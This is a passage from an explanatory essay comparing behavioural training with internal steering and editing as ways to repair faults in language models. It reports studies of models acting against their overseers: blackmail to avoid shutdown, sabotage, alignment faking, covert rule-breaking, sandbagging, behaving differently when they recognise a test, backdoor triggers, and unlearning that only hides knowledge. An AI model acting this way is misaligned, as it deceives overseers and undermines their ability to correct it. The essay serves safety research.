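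The loss formula explains much of this result. The safety training didn't include the trigger, and without it the models already gave good answers, so the loss was low and training changed little that mattered. A developer who knew about the trigger could probably have trained the behaviour away by adding examples that contained it, so the repair failed because the fault hadn't been noticed. Some hidden triggers are also easier to remove. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed this behaviour, at least in fairly small models.

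Something similar can happen without anyone planting a trigger. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with rewards on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage work and pretend to be aligned. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it used tools to carry out tasks as an agent. The safety training examples again didn't cover the situations where the fault appeared, and more varied examples helped.

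### A fault that a few hundred examples reversed

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained to behave badly on one narrow task also starts behaving badly on unrelated ones. Betley, Tan and colleagues described it in early 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. When asked a set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, for instance praising the idea of AI enslaving humans.

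In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside the model by using sparse autoencoders to compare its activations before and after the bad training. They found several features that corresponded to misaligned characters. One "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehaviour most strongly and could be used to predict which models would show it. This is among the best internal explanations found for a fault of this kind.

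The repair didn't require any knowledge of persona features, though. A few hundred benign examples were enough to restore good behaviour, and in the model trained on insecure code, 120 examples brought the measured rate of misaligned answers to zero. The benign examples didn't have to be about the same subject as the bad ones.

The internal evidence does help explain why so little training reversed such a large change in behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites findings that separately trained models end up with nearly the same direction in their activations, and argues that the bad training draws on a persona already in the model. If so, a little training is enough to bring out the persona or suppress it. But on this account, the benign examples suppress the behaviour without deleting the persona, since it was there before the fault appeared.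 Later training on bad examples could presumably bring the behaviour back.

Developers can also prevent this spread with inoculation prompting, which means adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaving it out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrated this by training a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The instruction had already made Spanish likely during training, so training changed the model's general behaviour less.

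MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this on the model that learned to cheat, telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. The repair changed only the prompt, so the spread of misalignment evidently depended on how the model interpreted its cheating. The drawback is that the model may still misbehave if a later prompt resembles the inoculating instruction, much as a model with a planted trigger would.

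### Training against covert actions

A fault that involves concealment is a harder test for black-box repair than emergent misalignment, which is easy to see once someone asks the right questions. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, tried to correct "covert actions", such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. For their study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they wrote principles against such conduct and trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models to recall the principles and reason about them before acting.

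The researchers then measured covert actions in 26 kinds of test unlike the training tasks, covering more than 180 environments. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The training also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had planted beforehand, although they still found misbehaviour when they searched further.

These are large reductions, but the models often mentioned in their chain of thought that someone might be evaluating them. The researchers varied how much a model's reasoning treated the situation as a test, and showed that awareness of being tested lowered the rate of covert actions while unawareness raised it. They therefore couldn't rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

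The formula for recognised tests, (1 − q) × f, gives a rough idea of how large that part could be. Suppose the training only taught o3 to recognise tests and had no effect on f, the rate of covert actions in situations o3 took to be real. The share of tests it failed to recognise would then have had to shrink by a factor of 13 ÷ 0.4, or about 32. If o3 had originally taken 80% of the tests to be real, it would now have to take only 2.5% to be real. Recognition alone seems unlikely to explain such a large change, so the training probably did improve the model's behaviour. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so.

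The researchers relied heavily on reading the models' reasoning, which let them see the role of awareness without examining activations. They warned that reading this reasoning will get harder as it moves further from ordinary English.

### Finding a cause by varying the training data

Developers can investigate the cause of a fault without examining the model's internals by changing its training data and observing how its behaviour changes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after its Claude 4 models blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three possible causes. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, something learned in another part of the training might have carried over, or the safety training might have had a gap that left the model to fall back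 on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

The evidence favours a gap in safety training as the cause of the blackmail. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, but the model was acting as an agent when it resorted to blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training affected how the model played the character of Claude and not how it behaved in general.

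The obvious repair, training the model on scenarios much like the tests with answers in which it declined to do anything wrong, worked poorly. The researchers did much better when they had Claude write the answers under an extra instruction to consider its values, then removed the instruction before training. These answers gave reasons against the bad action as well as avoiding it. A set of chats in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice worked even better for the amount of data used. The rates below are averages for Sonnet 4 over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

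| Training added | Amount of text | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, answers that decline | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, answers that also give ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

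The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. In a separate experiment, documents about those principles, mixed with stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

The fourth and last rows both show 1%, but the two kinds of training had different effects on other tests. The model trained on advice did better on a broader set of alignment tests, while Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the tests lowered the test score without reducing misalignment on other measures. They call this risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios. Sonnet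 4.5 showed the same pattern, with a blackmail rate near zero but far more frequent misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5.

Sonnet 4.5 sometimes resorted to blackmail when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. It is reasonable to suspect that training on test-like scenarios caused this recognition, but nobody has shown that it did. Either way, a behavioural check and an internal one both showed that the repair was narrower than the original score suggested.

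The argument about what caused the blackmail is weaker than the evidence that the repair worked. Better safety data could have helped whatever the cause, just as aspirin cures headaches that didn't come from a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues also argue against the other two explanations on the grounds that alignment improved during reinforcement learning. But the environments in that experiment were aimed at harmlessness, so the result is little evidence about whether training for other abilities had contributed. They admit that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, and that this limits how well they can predict the effects in new settings.

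Anthropic applied the lessons to every production model from Opus 4.5 on, and Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same tests. As far as those tests can show, this fixed the blackmail problem, but it didn't fix the general problem of unwanted behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four further failures in frontier models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. Training can repair faults like these once someone has thought of a scenario that reveals them.

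### Ten failures and an automated researcher

Most of these experiments concern a single fault, and the researchers may have picked an unusually easy one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults: sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the facts), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Zhang, Sleight and Benton had already automated safety fine-tuning in *A3* (2026) for a shorter list that included sycophancy and political bias.

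For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each copy proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, received a score from a separate evaluator, and tried again. The score combined three to five public benchmarks, and a method that failed to improve any one of them got zero. Claude couldn't see the test questions or train the small model on answers from a stronger one. The researchers then tried the best methods on another benchmark that Claude didn't know about, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

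On the hidden benchmark, the leading method reduced the failure in all ten cases. The improvements mostly held in conversations and in the larger models too. But when Claude worked towards only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise, which fits what Anthropic had found with its blackmail tests. Claude's best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures they made proposals for, but this is a weak comparison because the researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas.

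The faults usually became less frequent but did not disappear. One experiment tested a 32-billion-parameter model on a somewhat different list of ten problems. Its best acceptable version closed 54% of the gap to a perfect score on sexual content, but only 12% on misinformation and 9% on help with harmful tasks. Another version did much better on nearly everything, but the evaluator rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The small models also tended to get worse at following detailed instructions. Their scores on that test fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them, but the check for lost abilities could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

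Some of the repairs also used access to the model's internals. About 24% of the 1,601 methods that Claude proposed added steering, which changes activations directly, and the methods for jailbreaks combined fine-tuning with edits to an internal direction linked to refusal. So not all ten results are evidence that developers can manage without internal access.

In a smaller, cleaner experiment from the same study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 was allowed only to write training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, a set of roughly 2,400 examples brought the early Opus 4.8 to 65% on a behavioural audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. So a somewhat weaker model brought a stronger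 one most of the way to the released version's score by choosing training examples, without seeing its internals. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they note that their method can't target failures that are too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

### Knowledge that was hidden, not removed

Machine unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. This makes it a useful test of the difference between suppressing a behaviour and removing its cause. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* points out that earlier work often showed only weaker results, such as resistance to known jailbreaks. A model can resist these while the information remains in its weights.

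In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models from which other researchers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The main figures here come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

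That comparison is a black-box check that uses only a model's output probabilities, though these are more than the written answers alone provide. It was enough to show that the low scores were misleading. The internal analysis added an explanation, which according to 凤凰网 is that the methods that looked most successful on the standard test seem to work like a trigger that disrupts the model's calculations when the text is about cybersecurity. This trigger switches off an ability, unlike the one in *Sleeper Agents*, which switched on bad behaviour, but in both cases the rest of the model is largely unchanged.

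Other work from the same autumn also suggests that unlearning can change a model's answers without removing the underlying knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that cut a small model's compliance with hazardous requests by 91.4%, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the subject fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. According to the paper, this is because the method mainly teaches the model to refuse. In *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft Research study in which models seemed to have forgotten specific information until the researchers varied their questions. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten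 Facts* (2026). *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which unlearning did not last through later training.

Whether this matters depends on who controls the model. Reliable refusals may be enough for a company that runs a model on its own computers, since it can monitor users and repair new gaps. Once it releases the weights, other people can train the model further, and suppression gives much less protection. Similarly, a repair that only suppresses unwanted behaviour may not last if the developer keeps training the model on new tasks.

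Unlearning also shows the limits of using the same kind of test to guide a repair and to judge it. A method can lower multiple-choice scores by damaging the model's ability to answer such questions on one subject, without removing its knowledge of that subject. Shone and Dunlap's result means that a developer can't assume from a low score that the knowledge is gone. It doesn't prove that black-box training can never remove knowledge, since 9 of the 23 models didn't show the same pattern.

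### Checking a repair from the outside

A developer who checks only the fault being repaired may also miss damage elsewhere. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for unforeseen changes without examining a model's internals. The original and altered models are given the same prompts, and a third model suggests possible differences between their answers in plain language. A fourth model then tries to use each suggested difference to tell the two models' answers apart in a new, unlabelled set. The system keeps only the differences that pass a statistical test corrected for the large number of suggestions.

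To test the system, the researchers instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and left the other copy alone. The system identified the persona in every run, even though its prompts were about other subjects. On average, prompts on 65% of those subjects revealed it. The system also distinguished large changes from small ones. When the researchers compared a Llama model with a version trained on another model's reasoning, they confirmed differences in 108 of 135 areas of behaviour, but a narrower edit to a model's knowledge produced only 41.

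This improves on a fixed list of tests because nobody has to guess in advance what a repair might have broken. But the comparison covers only the answers to the chosen prompts. A persona affects nearly everything a model writes, whereas the *Sleeper Agents* models differed from ordinary ones only when the trigger was present. If no prompt contained the trigger, this method would presumably find no difference either.

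The case that developers need internal access is therefore weakest when it comes to changing the system. In these experiments, examples, rewards and prompts reduced every kind of fault that the developers could reliably provoke. Even where OpenAI had an internal explanation, it used ordinary examples for the repair. Black-box experiments can also trace a fault to a gap in the training, although they are less good at ruling out other possible causes. Developers can notice a fault from outside when someone can think of the situation that brings it out.

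The serious doubt is about the final check of whether a repair worked, and more tests of the same kind don't remove it. Checks that differed from the training exposed the weak repairs, and they didn't require looking inside the models. One put Sonnet 4.5 in unfamiliar situations, and the other measured the unlearned models' answer probabilities. Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests did require looking inside, and developers don't yet have a behavioural substitute they can fully trust for a model that can tell when it is being tested.

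## Experiments that repair behaviour by changing internal activity

A developer who finds a fault inside a model can try to repair it there, without collecting any training examples. The developer must read the relevant information from the model's internal activity, for instance that a patient's message describes an emergency, and then change that activity so that the model gives a better answer. Researchers can now read such information well, often with very simple tools, but changing the behaviour has proved much harder. A few experiments show this difference by measuring both in the same model.

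### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is the list of the probe's weights and b is a constant. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. Researchers set w and b by training the probe on examples with known labels. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, h = (2, 1), and training has produced w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1. The score is 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of 73%. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

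Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random example that has the property than to a random one that doesn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for an alarm, so it isn't the share of cases that a working system would catch.

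A steering vector can come from the same labelled examples. Researchers average the activations for texts with the property, average those for texts without it, and subtract the second average from the first to get v. While the model runs, they add a multiple of v to the activation at a chosen layer:

h' = h + αv

If the averages are (5, 1) and (2, 3), then v = (3, −2). With α = 0.5, an activation of (2, 2) becomes (3.5, 1), which the later layers then use. With α = −0.5, it becomes (0.5, 3), which pushes the model away from the property. A larger α has a stronger effect but also does more damage. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that the model followed instructions less well as steering strength increased, with every steering method it tested.

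The best direction for reading a concept from a model's activations can be a poor one for steering. Suppose the first number in an activation is the sum of a concept and some unrelated background, and the second number is the background alone. Subtracting the second number from the first recovers the concept exactly, so a well-trained probe will have weights close to (1, −1). But the concept only affects the first number, so the right vector for adding it is (1, 0). Steering with (1, −1) also changes the second number, which gives later layers the wrong value for the background. The difference of means avoids this mistake as long as the background is the same on average in texts with and without the concept.

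### Features and clamping

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses separate weights for reading and writing. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

The function σ sets weak or negative strengths to zero. Training brings x̂ close to x while penalising the use of many features at once, so that each activation becomes a sum of a few directions. No one specifies in advance which concepts the SAE should find. People or other models describe the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses the decoder's rows as the features' directions, because an encoder that detects a concept well may respond to other things too.

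To steer with an SAE, researchers clamp a feature, which means fixing its strength at a value a. They encode the activation, record what the SAE failed to rebuild (e = x − x̂), replace the feature's strength z_f with a, decode, and add e back. Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, which leaves:

x' = x + (a − z_f) d_f

where d_f is the feature's direction. Clamping a feature from 2 to 0 therefore subtracts 2d_f, and clamping it from 2 to 10 adds 8d_f. So this is ordinary steering with a dose that depends on the text. Its advantage is that the SAE supplies thousands of candidate directions before anyone knows which fault to look for.

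### Locating a fact and editing it

Activation patching tests whether a part of the model matters to an answer. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a version called causal tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When the researchers add random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then restore the original activations at one place in the noisy run, usually over several neighbouring layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those activations carried information about the fact.

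A method called ROME uses such results to choose where to rewrite a fact in the weights. It treats one matrix in a feed-forward step, W, as a memory that takes in a "key" and returns a "value". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the steps for changing an answer from "France" to "England". The researchers record the key k* that reaches W at the last token of the subject. They search for a value v* that would make the model answer "England" if W returned it. Then they add a matrix Δ to W so that:

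(W + Δ)k* ≈ v*

The simplest change Δ that makes the matrix W return v* for the key k* is (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ / (k*·k*). Adding it changes W's output for any other key k by (v* − Wk*)(k*·k)/(k*·k*), which is zero when the two keys are orthogonal. ROME also uses statistics from many other texts to limit these side effects.

ROME's edits were more precise than simple fine-tuning. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on a new fact always changed the answer, but the model then got nearly 90% of prompts about similar subjects wrong. For example, a model trained to place Paris in England might also place Marseille there. ROME's edits carried over to rephrased questions and mostly left similar subjects alone. This favours editing, although the comparison was with fine-tuning on a single statement, without examples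 of what should stay the same.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* also reported that edits worked best in the layers that causal tracing had picked out. That seemed to confirm the natural idea of finding the component responsible for a behaviour and then changing that component. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still use this idea to organise *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, their survey of more than 200 papers.

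Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit, using 652 individual facts in GPT-J, where the earlier result had relied on averages. For each fact, they measured how strongly causal tracing linked it to a layer and how well editing that layer worked. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. ROME successfully changed many facts that seemed to be stored in layers it doesn't edit.

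Part of the reason is that ROME worked almost everywhere. It scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so tracing had little variation left to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods and models. When they redesigned the task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. A possible explanation is that an edit can switch on a route through the network that the model wasn't using for that fact, in which case it doesn't matter much where the fact was originally stored.

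GPT-J is now a very old model, and replacing a fact is an unusually well-defined repair. The experiment still matters because restoring the activations at the identified location did restore the answer, yet knowing that location didn't help anyone decide where to make the change.

### A medical model that missed emergencies

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, ran the most direct test of whether a model's internal information can be used to correct its errors. They gave two language models 400 short medical cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 benign. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary open model, and Steerling-8B, which passes its calculations through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can adjust.

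Qwen flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), along with 40 of the benign cases. A linear probe on Qwen's activations did far better, with an AUROC of 98.2% at the best layer. Steerling flagged 51 hazards (35%) and 30% of the benign cases, so it barely distinguished the two.

The researchers then tried to correct the misses in four ways. In Steerling, they changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they clamped 20 SAE features, and in two further experiments they added a vector at a single layer. Each vector was the average activation for hazards the model had caught minus the average for hazards it had missed. They call one of these experiments activation patching, although it adds a vector in the same way as steering. The results for Steerling cover only the 132 hazards that physicians wrote for the study.

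| Change | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, SAE features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, patching at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
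| Qwen, steering at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The strongest steering worked best. It corrected 19 of the 79 original misses but lost 4 correct detections, so Qwen detected 80 hazards instead of 65, or about 56% instead of 45%. At α = 1, the vector did no better than a random one. At α = 5, it gained 10 cases overall, whereas a random vector lost 6, so the direction probably matters at higher strengths. The researchers ran out of computing time before finishing the random comparison at α = 10.

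Changing Steerling's hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones. Oddly, the most successful hazard setting switched the concepts off. A model that flagged 36% of hazards at random would "correct" about 36% of its misses on a second run and lose about 64% of its detections. Both Steerling rows roughly fit this pattern, so the changes may mainly have reshuffled its answers. Basu and colleagues also think the effect came from general disturbance. They found that 99.92% of the concept strengths were below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests the named concepts contributed very little to the model's output.

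### How much the medical experiment shows

Basu and colleagues describe a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 percentage points in Qwen. They get this by subtracting the 45% detection rate from the 98.2% AUROC, but these are different measures. Accuracy over all 400 cases is a fairer comparison, and it is about 96% for the probe and 70% for the model.

Even that overstates the gap, because the researchers scored answers by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed advice like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%, so about half of the 79 misses apparently weren't misses. Basu and colleagues point out that the same scoring applied before and after steering, so it shouldn't favour either. But it makes the 19 corrections harder to interpret, since some may only be changes of wording.

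The probe may also have had an easier task than the model. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from cases that a physician had made up, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source of a text, and labelled every made-up case a hazard, would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe already scored 96% at layer 0, before the model had done much processing of the text, which suggests that vocabulary and style carried much of the information the probe used. Its score therefore does not establish that the model had internally identified which patients were in danger but left this out of its answers.

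Steering may also have increased false alarms. The steering vector separates the hazards that Qwen flagged from those it missed, so it might only represent a tendency to recommend urgent action. If so, adding enough of it would raise detection without improving the model's judgement. Counting how many of the 256 benign cases the steered model flagged would help test this, but the paper doesn't report that number.

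The SAE result is weak evidence against SAEs in general. No ready-made SAE existed for this model, so the researchers trained one on the 400 cases, about 63,000 tokens in all. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token. Jørgensen and Hansen used SAEs with about 131,000 features, only 10 or 11 of them active at a time. Jørgensen and Hansen found that this degree of sparsity isn't crucial for steering, so the density alone may not explain the failure. But an effect of exactly zero is suspicious, especially since clamping random features also changed nothing. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The result would be the same if the change had been too small to matter, or if a programming error had kept it from reaching the rest of the model.

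The study tested two fairly small models on one task, using only changes made while the model runs, and didn't compare any of these methods with fine-tuning. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that training might succeed where steering failed, so their title's claim that mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors" is broader than their evidence. They do show that an excellent probe doesn't necessarily give a developer a way to repair the model, and that some apparent repairs are no better than random changes. They suggest instead running the probe alongside the model and sending suspicious cases to a person, which would help people notice errors but wouldn't improve the model.

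### Prompts and training compared with steering

*AxBench* includes the comparison with training that the medical experiment lacked. Wu and colleagues tested two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on 500 concepts. For each concept, they measured how well each method could detect it in a text and how well each could make the model include it in an answer.

Another language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the original instruction, and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, as with an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question.

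| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but nearly useless for steering. The difference of means detected concepts equally well and steered more than twice as effectively, as expected from the example with the background signal. Wu and colleagues also tried using labelled examples to choose a better SAE feature for each concept. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

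A count of the words in a text scored 0.914 on detection without using the model's activations. This supports the suspicion that the medical probe relied largely on vocabulary and style.

The best result for a method that changes activations came from training a single direction both to read the model's activations and to steer its behaviour. This suggests that steering fails partly because researchers steer with directions they made for reading. But the improvement came from adding ordinary training on example answers, which makes the method more like fine-tuning.

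*AxBench* tests whether methods can add a concept, such as a bridge, to a model's answers. Correction usually means removing something, and a prompt telling a model to stop may not work. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the SAE features had automatic labels of doubtful quality. Jørgensen and Hansen based a partial rebuttal on this weakness. They matched features to the tags on online forum questions, kept the 50 best matches from each forum, and chose a steering strength for each one. SAE steering with these features scored close to LoRA but still below prompting. This shows that some features steer well, but because only the best matches were kept, a developer who needs to correct a particular fault may not find one that does. Despite their result, Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and think it makes a model less useful in production.

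Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's disappointing test of SAEs as detectors. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on datasets and jailbreaks left out of training. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. A probe that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples, and one that used about 20 did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half the gap. The SAE did help the team quickly find accidental differences between the datasets, such as how the prompts ended, which they then removed. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such flaws with simpler methods.

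More encouragingly, *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that a linear probe can predict from the activations whether a model is about to use a tool, such as a calculator, and that steering can reverse the decision. Steering may have worked better here than in the medical experiment because this probe predicted what the model would do, while the medical probe predicted what was true of the patient. In the medical experiment, the vector that helped somewhat also came from the model's own decisions, and it pointed in a noticeably different direction from the one that separated hazardous cases from benign ones. To change a decision, it seems better to start with activations that predict the decision than with activations that represent a fact the model should have acted on. The developer still needs some other way to find out which decisions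 to reverse.

### Changing activations during training

Developers can also change a model's internal activity during fine-tuning to influence what it learns. Two methods from 2025 do this in opposite ways.

Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits, such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a plain-language description of a trait, by taking the difference in average activations between answers that show the trait and answers that don't. They can use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it while the model runs. In preventative steering, they add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. This follows the same reasoning as inoculation prompting, with the vector taking the place of the instruction.

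Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the unwanted concept out of the activations throughout training. For a direction v of length 1, the calculation is:

h' = h − (h·v)v

If the concept's direction is v = (1, 0), removing it changes an activation of (3, 1) to (0, 1). The model can't use that direction during training, so it has to learn the task some other way. The developer stops removing the concept after training.

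*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with others across nine experiments and five families of models. Each experiment used training data with one trait that the model should learn and one that it shouldn't. In one, the data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the model had to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Testing for both traits is better than only measuring whether the unwanted one disappears, because a method that stops the model from learning anything would pass the simpler test.

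On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best compromises among the existing methods, and concept ablation fine-tuning did less well, but results varied a lot between experiments and the uncertainty was large. Preventative steering had a clearer advantage over inoculation prompting when a prompt couldn't bring out the unwanted trait. For example, a model that refuses to write hate speech will also refuse when the inoculation prompt asks for it, so the prompt can't inoculate against it. In three such experiments, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked well in two of them.

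This is some of the better evidence that access to activations can help correct unwanted behaviour. But Riché and colleagues' own method worked well in all three experiments without finding a direction in the activations. They fine-tuned a small add-on to show the unwanted trait, attached it while the model learned the main task, and then discarded it. That requires access to the weights but no understanding of what is in them, so preventative steering was useful here but not necessary.

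All these methods intervene on what a model learns, and training against an internal signal can make that signal unreliable.

### Preventing a fault and removing it later

Emergent misalignment lets researchers compare prevention with later repair. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a test on a 14-billion-parameter model. Before any bad training, Nadaf, the paper's author, had the model read identical answers after a prompt that presented the speaker as either reckless or careful, and used the differences in activations to find a small set of "persona" directions. Adding these directions to the untouched model led it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, so they could influence its behaviour.

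When Nadaf removed the directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing random directions left it at 27.5%. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from showing the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. That loss may not matter here, because the behaviour was itself bad advice, but it might make the method less attractive to a developer who wanted the model to learn a useful task from flawed data.

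Removing the same directions from a model after the bad training worked much less well, eliminating only about 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the finished model's weights, and none of them removed the misalignment. All three translated the persona directions into weights in the same way, and the translated directions barely overlapped with those that mattered, so another kind of edit might still work. Still, knowing directions that could cause or prevent the misalignment wasn't enough to remove it afterwards.

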